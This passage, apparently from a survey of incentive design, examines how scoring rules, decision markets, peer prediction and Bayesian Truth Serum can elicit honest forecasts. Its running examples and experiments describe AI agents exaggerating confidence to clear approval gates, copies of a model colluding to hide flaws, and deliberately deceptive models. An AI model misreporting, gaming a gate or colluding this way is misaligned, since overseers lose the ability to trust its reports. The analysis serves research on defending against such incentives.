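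In this example the dishonest report at least leads to fewer incidents. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example where the dishonest report does harm. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react to the forecast. Under the paper's formula for this reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing any of them makes a run exactly as likely as forecast. With the Brier payment, their expected payments are 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91. But the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected payment of 0.946. The bank would probably have survived if the AI had honestly forecast 10%.

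Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem in general. Under any such rule, there are cases where the only self-consistent forecast scores worse than another forecast. If chance determines how the event responds to the forecast, then under fairly mild conditions the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at the extremes of the scale. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in a model that includes audits, and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it in that model.

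The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast influences the event. Let L be the largest change in the event's probability per point of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier rule, the best report, r, differs from the resulting probability by at most L × |r − ½|. If L is 0.2, the error can reach 10 percentage points, and simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues confirm that errors this large occur. In another 948 simulated cases, each with five possible outcomes, they found an average error of 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities.

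For a yes-or-no event, an elicitor that knows an upper limit on L can make the error as small as it likes. The error is at most L times the ratio of the curve G's slope to its curvature, so the elicitor needs a curve whose curvature is much greater than its slope. An exponential curve, G(p) = e^(60p), keeps the error within one percentage point when L is 0.6. If the event is harmful, the elicitor should use the mirror image, e^(−60p), which always slopes downwards and so never rewards causing the event. With this curve, however, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much near 33% as near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such small errors must have stakes that vary enormously. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

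Sometimes no forecast can match the probability that results from announcing it. Suppose an incident has a 30% chance, but customers install safeguards if the developer forecasts more than 20%, which cuts the chance to 2%. Any forecast of 20% or less is too low because the chance stays at 30%, and any higher forecast is too high because the chance falls to 2%. A forecast just above 20% earns the highest Brier payment, about 0.95 on average, compared with at most 0.78 for a forecast that doesn't prompt the safeguards. This exaggeration is probably welcome because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says, people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn into self-negating prophecies. But if the forecast decides whether a regulator approves the system, the developer has an incentive to report a low figure.

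A reporter that ignores its own influence does not exploit it. Suppose an AI system is repeatedly retrained to match the latest incident rate in the example with the attackers. If it starts by forecasting zero, the chance of an incident is 10%, so it next forecasts 10%, then 16%, then 19.6%, and approaches 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts, and that markets reach approximately self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little effect on the price. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways in which an AI system could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trained it to. It might search for the answer with the highest expected score, or competition might favour systems that do. A system trained only on historical data might also start to exploit its influence once deployment lets it affect outcomes.

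### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to reward a forecast only when nobody has read it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. Usually, the oracle answers and is shut down without a reward, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, a random draw hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. The oracle can't gain by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

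The forecasts people do read may still be wrong. In the example with the attackers, suppose the chance of an incident is 10% if nobody sees a forecast. The oracle honestly answers 10%, but if people read the answer, the chance rises to 16%. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same effect in an experiment with a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit becomes the sum of 70% of what it would have been and 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. Training reduced the network's error to zero on unread forecasts, but not on the forecasts people read.

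The design works only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automated system, for example by influencing what it records, and if nobody asks another oracle the same question after the first answer has been hidden. Otherwise the first oracle might base its forecast on how people would react to the second one's answer. Hiding answers also means that a useful warning will occasionally go unread. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids this problem by hiding answers only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

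The method is much less suitable for a company, which cares about what its readers think as well as the payment. With a $1 million stake, the developer that gained $1,000 for each percentage point it took off its published figure reported 5% instead of 10%. If only one forecast in a hundred is hidden and scored, the expected penalty for lying is a hundred times smaller, and at the same stake the developer reports zero. The stake would have to rise to about $99 million to bring the report back to 5%.

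Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest restricting the oracle to a short list of safe answers, so that it can't manipulate people through its choice of words. This restriction doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because even a number can change the outcome. The developer in the example with the attackers reports only a number, and the report still changes the chance of an incident.

### Setting forecasters against each other

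Hudson proposes paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier rule, this is the Even Odds bet. Suppose both forecasters understand how attackers respond to the average of the two reports. If both report zero, the chance of an incident is 10%, and either forecaster can gain by raising their report. If both report 25%, neither can gain by changing their report. Making the incident less likely no longer helps a forecaster, because it would raise the other's score too.

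Hudson's main theorem covers a more general case, in which a decision-maker asks two or more forecasters what would happen under each of several actions and then chooses one. The forecasters all know the true probabilities, and the decision-maker goes by the most favourable forecast for each action. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would choose if they knew those probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may be inaccurate, because nobody finds out what would have happened, but the forecasters gain nothing by lying about them. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all forecasters, actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

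Hudson tested the idea by training models in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the choice towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first, then fell sharply. Models trained on a zero-sum score kept improving, and the decisions based on their forecasts improved too. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The results are encouraging, but the environment was far simpler than any real forecasting problem.

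The theorem assumes that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose that, in the example with the attackers, one forecaster mistakenly reports zero and won't change that report. The other does best by reporting 25%, which makes the chance of an incident 17.5%. An honest report would have been about 14%, but the better-informed forecaster gains by moving the chance of an incident further from the rival's forecast. Hudson found no such dishonesty in experiments where the two predictions differed slightly, but acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet cover forecasters with different information.

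Zero-sum payments also don't stop a forecaster from causing the event directly. Suppose a developer reports 10%, an outside forecaster reports 2%, and the stake is $1 million. The developer wins about $150,000 if an incident happens and loses about $10,000 if not, so it is $160,000 better off with an incident. The fine would remove this incentive, but the payments would no longer be zero-sum.

Another problem arises if the forecasters share a motive outside the payment. Two copies of the same AI system might both want the public to hear a low figure. If both report zero, their scores are equal, so neither loses anything. A comment on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* similarly argues that zero-sum payments remove the incentive to make outcomes more predictable, but that other incentives to manipulate may remain.

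### Limiting the stake

The elicitor can also keep the stake too small to make changing the event worthwhile. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies workers who forecast their own actions. In one example, a worker who will photograph a site the next day prefers daytime if it is sunny (a 70% chance) and night if it is raining (10%), and has no preference if it is cloudy (20%). With a maximum reward of 5 under the spherical rule, the worker does best by forecasting a 90% chance of daytime and choosing daytime whenever it is cloudy. With a maximum reward of 10, the worker does best by forecasting daytime with certainty and going out during the day even in the rain. The paper proves that under a strictly proper rule, the worker does best by making the forecast accurate, and never gives up more than the maximum reward to do so.

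If a developer has a $1 million stake and believes the chance of an incident is 10%, staging one is unprofitable as long as it would cost the developer more than $100,000. Most serious incidents would presumably cost far more. But a small stake also gives the developer less reason to be honest. With the $10 million stake that kept the same developer's understatement to half a percentage point, staging an incident is profitable if it would cost the developer less than $1 million. At that stake, if the developer honestly reports 10% and an incident happens, hiding it is worth $8 million, not counting the fine.

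Limiting the stake doesn't help when the forecast itself changes the event. In the example with the attackers, a report of zero earns more than a report of 25% whether the stake is $1 or $1 million. The limit works only on reporters who would lose something else by changing the event. A company usually would, but an AI system whose only goal is a high score would not, so even a tiny stake could give it a reason to cause an incident.

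## When the report decides what is allowed

An elicitor often asks for a probability to decide what the reporter may do. A coding agent might be allowed to change a live system without human approval only if it reports at least a 90% chance that the change will work. A regulator might let a developer release a model only if the developer puts the chance of a serious incident at 5% or less. In such cases, the reporter usually wants the permission that depends on its report.

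A scoring rule does little to stop a developer from misreporting a probability to get permission for a release. Suppose the developer believes the chance is 10%, but reporting 5% would secure a release worth $100 million to it. Under the Brier payment with a $1 million stake, reporting 5% costs it $2,500 in expectation. The stake would have to exceed $40 billion for the developer to do better by reporting 10%.

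### The cost of clearing the gate

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work out how an AI agent would respond to such a gate. The agent knows the probability p that its action will succeed, and it reports r. Its payoff is

w_C × (Brier payment) + w_A × q(r) × R,

where w_C is the weight on calibration, w_A is the weight on autonomy, q(r) is the chance that the elicitor approves the action after a report of r, and R is the value of the task to the agent, between 0 and 1. If the elicitor refuses, the agent gets only the first term. The examples below set R to 1.

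Suppose first that approval is proportional to the report, so that q(r) = r. The agent is then like the developer that gained $1,000 for each percentage point it took off its published figure, except that it gains by reporting more. Its best report is

r = p + w_A/(2w_C).

If autonomy has a fifth of the weight of calibration, the agent adds 10 percentage points to every report, up to the limit of 100%. An elicitor who knows the weights can subtract the 10 points. But a proportional gate is a poor safeguard, because it approves half of the actions that have a 40% chance of success.

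If approval requires a reported 90% chance of success, an agent whose action has a 70% chance gains nothing from a small exaggeration. It has to report 90%, which lowers its expected score by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 times the calibration weight. It will therefore lie if approval is worth more than 4% of that weight. If approval is worth 25% of the weight, the agent reports 90% for every action with a chance of success between 40% and 90%.

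The elicitor can respond by setting the threshold higher than the probability it actually requires. Suppose it wants to approve actions that are at least 70% likely to succeed, and approval is worth 4% of the calibration weight. If it sets the threshold at 90%, the agent will exaggerate to get actions between 70% and 90% approved, but lying about actions below 70% isn't worthwhile. The elicitor then approves exactly the actions it wanted to, although many of the reports it receives are false. Lovén and colleagues prove that such a threshold is the best gate when every task is worth the same to the agent, and that no straight-line gate does as well. However, because reports can't go above 100%, the higher the probability an elicitor requires, the less approval can be worth if the method is to work. An elicitor that requires 90% can use it only if approval is worth at most 1% of the calibration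 weight.

The elicitor could also compare the agent's reports with its success rate. By a standard bound, about 150 tasks are enough to detect an average exaggeration of 20 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance each of a false alarm and a miss. For an exaggeration of 2 points, the same bound gives about 15,000 tasks.

### Helpful, calibrated and autonomous

The trilemma in the paper's title concerns three goals. An agent is fully helpful if it always chooses the most valuable action, calibrated if it reports the exact chance of success on each task, and autonomous if the elicitor always approves. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can achieve all three if, on some share of tasks, the most valuable action's chance of success is below the lowest report that the elicitor would approve at least half the time.

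On a task where the most helpful action is unreliable, a helpful agent picks that action, a calibrated agent reports the action's true chance of success, and the elicitor will probably refuse. With a sharp threshold, the agent can be any two of helpful, calibrated and able to act alone. It can report honestly and accept refusals, exaggerate and act alone, or choose a safer action, such as a smaller change to the code, as long as every task has one that is reliable enough to pass.

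The theorem seems close to restating the purpose of a gate, since an elicitor who refuses unreliable actions will refuse some of an honest agent's proposals. The calculation of when an agent gains by lying is more informative, because it shows which of the three goals the agent will give up.

The theorem also depends on a stricter definition of calibration than the usual one, which only compares stated probabilities with frequencies. Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and the rest have a 70% chance. If the agent reports 90% for every task, it will succeed on 90% of them. It is calibrated in the usual sense, and it always picks the best action and clears a 90% threshold. But its reports don't help the elicitor tell the two kinds of task apart, so a developer that advertises good average calibration has not shown that a gate based on its agent's reports would work.

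### The experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions with best-of-N selection, in which a program generates N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weights language model, 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks, and generated up to 32 answers for each. They measured confidence by the average probability the model had assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. Asking the model for its confidence had proved useless, because it stated 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest.

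A program that knew the correct answers then kept the answer with the highest total of Brier payment plus a bonus for confidence above a threshold. The researchers combined six values of N, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and five random seeds into 540 configurations.

Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers instead of taking a single one cut the average Brier score by 0.277, or about half. The effect size, which is the average change divided by its standard deviation across tasks, was 1.31. With the largest bonus, the Brier score was 0.113 higher than with no bonus, an increase of 41% and an effect size of 1.10. These figures imply scores of about 0.55 without selection, 0.27 with selection and no bonus, and 0.39 with selection and the largest bonus. Selection therefore improved the scores even when the bonus worsened them, presumably because the program had access to the right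 answers, which an elicitor deciding whether to approve an action doesn't have.

The selected answers also bunched just above the threshold, as the theory predicts. On tasks where the model's usual success rate was below the 70% threshold, 65.8% of the selected answers had confidence levels between 70% and 80%, compared with 18.6% of answers taken without selection. Exaggeration grew with the size of the bonus and levelled off once the bonus equalled the calibration weight.

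The largest reported effect, 5.35, is much less meaningful. It compares exaggeration on tasks below the threshold with exaggeration on the others, and Lovén and colleagues warn that their method inflates it. When they selected answers at random, the bunching and the effect of the bonus disappeared, but this difference remained, with an effect size of 6.47. It reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks, which would be there without a gate.

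All five of the paper's statistical tests led to the same conclusions on two more open-weights models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, where the bonus worsened the Brier score with effect sizes of 0.76 and 1.06. Yi was a planned substitute for Mistral 7B, which had failed a check on how many of its answers the software could read. The researchers revised two of the five tests after initially specifying them, and they disclose both versions.

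The experiment involved no training. The program picked confident answers because its formula rewarded them, so some effect was almost guaranteed if the answers varied enough. The experiment showed that a small model's ordinary answers vary enough for a bonus to change the selected confidence a great deal. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more common, could draw on the same variation, but Lovén and colleagues leave open whether it would teach a model to exaggerate.

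Whether training keeps an agent honest may depend on how widely it explores. An agent that believes an outcome is 70% likely loses a little by reporting 75% and still doesn't pass a 90% threshold, so training that tries only small changes could leave it honest. If its reports instead follow a bell curve centred on 70%, a few will pass the threshold by chance. Lovén and colleagues prove that policy gradient, a common training method, then pushes the average report upwards.

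### Decision markets

Lovén and colleagues assume that the elicitor scores every report, even when it refuses the action. This is realistic for a maths answer that someone can check, but nobody finds out whether a model that was never released would have caused an incident. Researchers on decision markets have studied this problem since 2010.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Experts forecast what would follow from each action, the decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast, and the organiser cancels the bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm (2010) found that this gives experts bad incentives. They proved that when the decision-maker takes the action most likely to succeed, no symmetric scoring rule has the incentive properties they wanted, even for a single expert, though they constructed an asymmetric rule that does. They also proved that in a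 market with several traders, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind, the organiser cancels the bets on solar, and the expert earns nothing for the correction. If the expert also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn (2/3 − 1/3)² = 1/9 under the Brier payment for correcting the solar forecast. The company ends up with the worse investment because the expert can be paid only for forecasts about the option the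 company chooses.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by the same group, proposes a fix. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, and divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the company picks the investment with the better forecast nine times out of ten and the other one time in ten. When it picks solar despite solar having the worse forecast, it multiplies the solar score by ten. The expert now earns 1/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast, whichever investment looks better. The false claim about wind loses the expert (2/5)² = 0.16 on average, which is more than the 1/9 earned from the correction.

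Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker needs the randomness to make every honest forecast strictly the best one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) applies the same fix to a market where experts trade tickets instead of receiving scores.

Acting at random is tolerable for decisions about wind and solar but not for releasing a dangerous model. Suppose an incident would cost $10 billion, and a regulator releases one in a thousand of the models it would otherwise refuse. If each of those models has a 10% chance of causing an incident once released, the expected harm is $1 million for each model the regulator would otherwise refuse. The regulator must also multiply the scores for those releases by a thousand, which turns a $1 million stake into $1 billion. If it releases only one in a million, the expected harm falls to $1,000, but the stake becomes $1 trillion.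 *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that passes the organiser's financial risk to a third party, but insurance doesn't make the release any safer. A regulator whose random draw requires it to release a dangerous model will also want to draw again, and if developers expect this, they lose the incentive to be honest about the models it would refuse.

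Using several reporters may avoid the need for a lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) studies people who report at the same time without seeing one another's reports. Under certain technical conditions, a fixed rule can determine the decision from the reports, because each reporter's uncertainty about the decision replaces the randomness of a lottery. Reporters who discuss their reports beforehand can remove that uncertainty.

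### When the elicitor always takes the advice

Some decision-makers will not act at random. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider one who always follows an expert's recommendation, then pays the expert based on the forecast and the outcome. A Brier payment would encourage bad advice because it pays most when the outcome is certain. If one plan has a 60% chance of success and another is certain to fail, the expert earns more by recommending the second.

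Their solution is to sell the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the shares cost 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. An expert who recommends the first plan buys the 60 cheapest shares, which reveals the 60% chance of success. Recommending the second plan would make the shares worthless. If the decision-maker consults several experts, none may profit from the project's failure, so nobody can sell shares short.

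Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that gives the expert no reason to give bad advice can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended plan, not about the rest of the forecast. For example, a 1% chance of losing $100 million has the same expected cost as a 50% chance of losing $2 million, so an expert loses nothing by reporting one as the other. A regulator that needs the probability of a catastrophe therefore can't rely on such a payment to elicit it.

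### Removing the reason to lie

The idea of shares also suggests a remedy for the coding agent, which exaggerates because approval benefits it even when the action fails. Suppose the agent gains 1 point when an approved action succeeds and loses 9 when one fails. At a 70% chance of success, approval is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points. Approval now benefits the agent only when the chance of success is above 90%, which is also the elicitor's threshold. Adding a Brier payment makes reporting its exact estimate the agent's best choice, though it still can't act alone on every task.

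The same approach works for the developer with a $100 million release. If it had to pay $2 billion after an incident, it would want to release only when it believed the chance of an incident was 5% or less. The $2 billion is a twentieth of the $40 billion stake that the Brier payment needed. However, the developer must be able to pay, and it would have a strong motive to hide an incident.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes another option, compensating the expert for whatever it loses when the decision goes against its interests. A regulator would have to pay every refused developer $100 million, which would attract applications from companies with nothing worth releasing. Someone training an AI system can offer the same compensation for free, since it is only a number in the reward, but they have to know how much the system values approval.

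Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is commitment, in which the elicitor decides in advance which kinds of task the agent may do alone and passes the rest to a competent person or a better system. This keeps the work useful, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to be honest. Lovén and colleagues assume that some enforcement technology blocks any departure from the agreed policy, including false reports. An elicitor with that technology would hardly need a scoring rule.

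The second proposal is to separate the reporter from whoever benefits. One model acts, and a second model, the critic, estimates the chance of success and earns only the Brier payment. This is the better of the two because the critic gains nothing by exaggerating, but the critic needs as much information about the action as the model that takes it. A critic with a good average score can still make dangerous mistakes. Suppose the true chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its expected Brier payment falls by only 0.0004, but about 0.8% of all tasks are wrongly approved. For a company, the critic would be an outside evaluator, which is not fully separate if it hopes the company will hire it again.

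Random audits can support any of these schemes, but auditing a single outcome reveals little, because an action with a 70% chance of success usually succeeds. The stake must also rise to make up for the reports that nobody scores. An auditor can run an AI agent on the same task many times from the same starting point, which is rarely possible with people. Suppose the agent claims a 90% chance of success, and the auditor flags the claim if 15 or fewer of 20 fresh runs succeed. This catches about 76% of the claims where the true chance is 70%, and wrongly flags about 4% of the honest ones. The runs must happen in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where failures do no harm, and the agent must not be able to tell that it is in one. No such test exists for the decision to release a model to the public, because the sandbox doesn't include the attackers and customers who determine the risk.

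## Claims whose truth is never observed

All the payments described so far depend on an outcome that someone can observe, but some claims about AI systems never have one. One example is the claim that a model has a hidden aim. The model's later behaviour is evidence but may not settle the claim, because a model may never get a chance to act on a hidden aim, or may do the same damage by mistake without having one. No accepted test shows whether a model has experiences. If a model reports that a million-line program has no security flaw, perhaps nobody can check the report.

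A bet can sometimes work without a settlement date. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) start with claims that will eventually be confirmed if true, such as "someone will publicly break this safeguard". A ticket on that claim pays when someone does. A ticket on the opposite claim, that nobody ever will, can pay $1 at once, which the holder returns if someone breaks the safeguard. Neither method works for "some safeguard exists that no attack will ever break", because one safeguard's failure doesn't refute the claim and one safeguard's survival so far doesn't prove it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that for claims with enough alternations of "some" and "every", no computable ticket value or scoring rule is guaranteed to approach the right payment, however long the elicitor waits.

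One alternative is a game in which one bettor names safeguards, the other names attacks, and a test decides who wins. The price of a place in the game is not quite a probability, since someone who is sure that an unbreakable safeguard exists but can't name one would pay little to play. The game also has to end in a test that someone can run, so it doesn't help with claims about experience.

### Peer prediction

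In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser replaced the missing outcome with another person's answer. Suppose someone asks several reviewers whether a program has a security flaw, and can't check their answers. Three in eight such programs have one. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of seeing a flaw if there is one, and a 10% chance of thinking they see one if there isn't. A reviewer who thinks they see a flaw is then 75% sure that it is real, and gives a 40% chance that another reviewer sees one too. A reviewer who sees nothing gives a 20% chance that another reviewer sees one.

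Paying reviewers to agree with each other would fail, because a reviewer who sees a flaw expects a 60% chance of agreement from answering "sound" and only a 40% chance from answering "flawed". Under peer prediction, the elicitor converts each answer into a forecast of another reviewer's answer and gives the reviewer the Brier payment for that forecast. Answering "flawed" becomes a forecast that the other reviewer has a 40% chance of answering "flawed", and answering "sound" becomes a forecast that the chance is 20%. A reviewer who saw a flaw then expects 0.76 from reporting it and 0.72 from hiding it. A reviewer who saw no flaw expects 0.84 from saying so and 0.80 from inventing one.

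The elicitor has to know all these figures in advance, and the reviewers have to agree with them, which economists call having a common prior. Each reviewer must also expect the others to be honest. If they all expect one another to answer "sound", each earns 0.96 by answering "sound" and 0.84 by answering "flawed", so nobody has a reason to deviate. This equilibrium is uninformative because the answers don't depend on what anyone saw. Reviewers also earn more in it than they would by all being honest, which earns each of them 0.82 on average.

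*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) confirms that reporters often earn more in dishonest equilibria of the original method than by telling the truth. It also shows that, in a large class of mechanisms that do not require the prior, honest reporting can never earn strictly more than relabelling the answers. If all the reviewers swap "flawed" and "sound", for example, the pattern of agreement is unchanged. Under the mechanism the paper proposes, honest reporting earns as much as any relabelling equilibrium and more than every other equilibrium in which all reporters use the same strategy.

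Another way to discourage uninformative predictions is to pay traders only for moving a market price. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a market that uses the last trader's prediction in place of the outcome and stops at random, so that nobody knows who will be last. It is still an equilibrium for everyone to repeat the same uninformative prediction, but they all then earn zero, which is less than honest traders expect to earn.

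Evidence from human participants is discouraging. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which people answered truthfully more often for a fixed payment than for peer prediction payments. Like the students who saw the winning chances under the binarized rule, these participants seem to have taken the incentive as a reason to lie.

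### Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the elicitor to know the prior. Each reporter gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts. The first rewards an answer for being more common than the reporters predicted:

ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share).

The average is a geometric mean. The second part is a logarithmic score for the reporter's own prediction, which the elicitor can check by counting the answers.

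In the reviewer example, those who saw a flaw predict that 40% will answer "flawed", and the rest predict 20%. With many honest reviewers, the first part of the score is as follows.

| | Share answering "flawed" | Average predicted share | Score for "flawed" | Score for "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a flaw | 50% | 28% | +0.57 | −0.33 |
| There is no flaw | 10% | 21% | −0.76 | +0.15 |

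A reviewer who saw a flaw is 75% sure of being in the first row, so they expect +0.24 from answering "flawed" and −0.21 from answering "sound". A reviewer who saw nothing expects −0.43 from "flawed" and +0.03 from "sound". Both therefore expect to do better by answering honestly, even though "sound" is the more common answer overall and the elicitor never learns whether there was a flaw.

The Truth Serum requires reporters to share a prior, but the elicitor doesn't have to know it, as Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) state in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. The proof also requires a large group whose members form their impressions independently, given how common each impression is. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes the mechanism less exactly, as not needing a common prior.

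The Truth Serum also gives a group little reason to report honestly rather than withhold what it knows. If the elicitor weights the two parts equally, all the scores add up to zero whatever anyone reports, so a group that shares its winnings earns nothing whether or not its members are honest. Honest reviewers gain 0.08 each on average from the first part and lose the same amount on their predictions. If they all answer "sound" and predict that everyone will, both parts are zero.

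### Language models as peers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to written answers. A language model called the expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. In the reviewers' case, an answer of "flawed" would raise the expert's probability that a peer says the same from 25% to 40%. The reviewer would then score 0.47 if the peer does say "flawed" and −0.22 if not. A reviewer who saw a flaw expects to score about +0.05 by reporting it and −0.05 by hiding it.

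When participants share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium of this scheme, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average payoff. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, as long as the participants and experts are numerous enough, they are drawn from the same population, and their disagreements are bounded.

In one test, researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of a Llama model, one of them told to deceive, then answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 domains. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. Training the first model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, over 120,000 pairs, restored most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than using the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model, though neither method used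 the correct answers.

In a separate evaluation, a language model acting as judge did worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceivers were over 100 times the expert's size, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. This is good evidence that a weak model can expose lies it could not recognize by reading them. But the lies came from models told to deceive, and in the training experiment three of the four participants were answering honestly. The theorems cover the case where a single model deviates while the rest stay honest, and Qiu and colleagues largely leave open what happens when models collude.

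Qiu and colleagues use an example in their slides to show why informed reporters have an advantage. It asks how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes as it rolls around a circle of radius 3. Most people answer 3, but the correct answer is 4. Someone who knows this can often predict the common mistake, while someone who makes the mistake is unlikely to predict the correct answer. The slides also describe a gap in the incentive: a model that knows something nobody else knows gets no reward for revealing it, because the information doesn't help anyone predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest using larger and more diverse groups, but call this closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

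Mytsyk and colleagues use a group of samples from a single model to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adapt an answer to what the user seems to believe. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times under pressure from a user, and each time it also predicts, from 0 to 100, how the group will answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the responses with the highest Truth Serum scores more common. On the main benchmark, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers did about as well, so the method is mainly useful when those answers are unavailable. It also takes considerably more computation than three rival methods that require correct answers.

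The theory may not explain this success. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a version for small groups that also makes honesty an equilibrium, and it did not reduce sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum, which asks for no predictions but gives rarer answers a larger reward, did reduce it. They conjecture that the larger reward for rare answers caused the reduction, perhaps because sycophantic answers are common. If so, the result might differ for a model whose honest answers are the common ones.

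### When the peers share their errors

Samples from one model have a common prior almost automatically, which is convenient for the proofs. But Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the Truth Serum can recover the model's own belief from these samples, not the correct answer. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of flaw in 95 of 100 samples, and every sample predicts that 10% of the group will answer "flawed". The five correct answers each score ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.69 on the first part, and the 95 wrong ones each score +0.05. Training on these scores would make the correct answer even rarer. If every sample had predicted 2%, the correct answers would each have scored +0.92. The method therefore favors a rare correct answer only if the model underestimates how often it gives that answer.

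If the model misses the flaw in every sample, all the answers agree and comparing them cannot reveal it. Mytsyk and colleagues cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who warn that polling language models gives no consistent gain in accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions. Models from different companies may be better peers, but they are often trained on similar data, so their errors may overlap too.

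Shared motives are a worse problem than shared mistakes. If every copy of a model has a motive to hide flaws in its code, each can expect the others to answer "sound", so "sound" becomes its best answer too. The copies can reach this uninformative equilibrium without communicating. An elicitor could add honest reviewers to the group, but would need enough of them to change what the copies expect, and a way to know that they are honest.

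### Rewarding a model for moving a price

Market making uses arguments instead of a second answer. One model, the market maker, gives a probability, and another, the trader, presents arguments to move it as far as possible. The process is meant to settle on a probability that no further argument would change. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader profits by moving the price towards the eventual outcome. Here no outcome is observed, so a misleading argument that moves the probability by 20 points earns the trader as much credit as a sound one that moves it equally far.

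Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested this with the same model in both roles. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 20 points of one another. They compared the accuracy of the first and final judgments on five benchmarks of factual, ethical and commonsense questions. Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. GPT models gained 2.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but lost a point on questions about justice. The larger of two open-weights GPT models lost 3.3 points on everyday moral dilemmas.

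These gains are weak evidence that the incentive works. The trader followed a prompt and was not trained on a reward, and the market maker may have improved because it had more chances to think. Gho and colleagues assume that both models act in good faith and acknowledge that a trader rewarded for moving the price might deceive. The researchers could also measure the gains only because the benchmarks had correct answers.

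### Consistency checks

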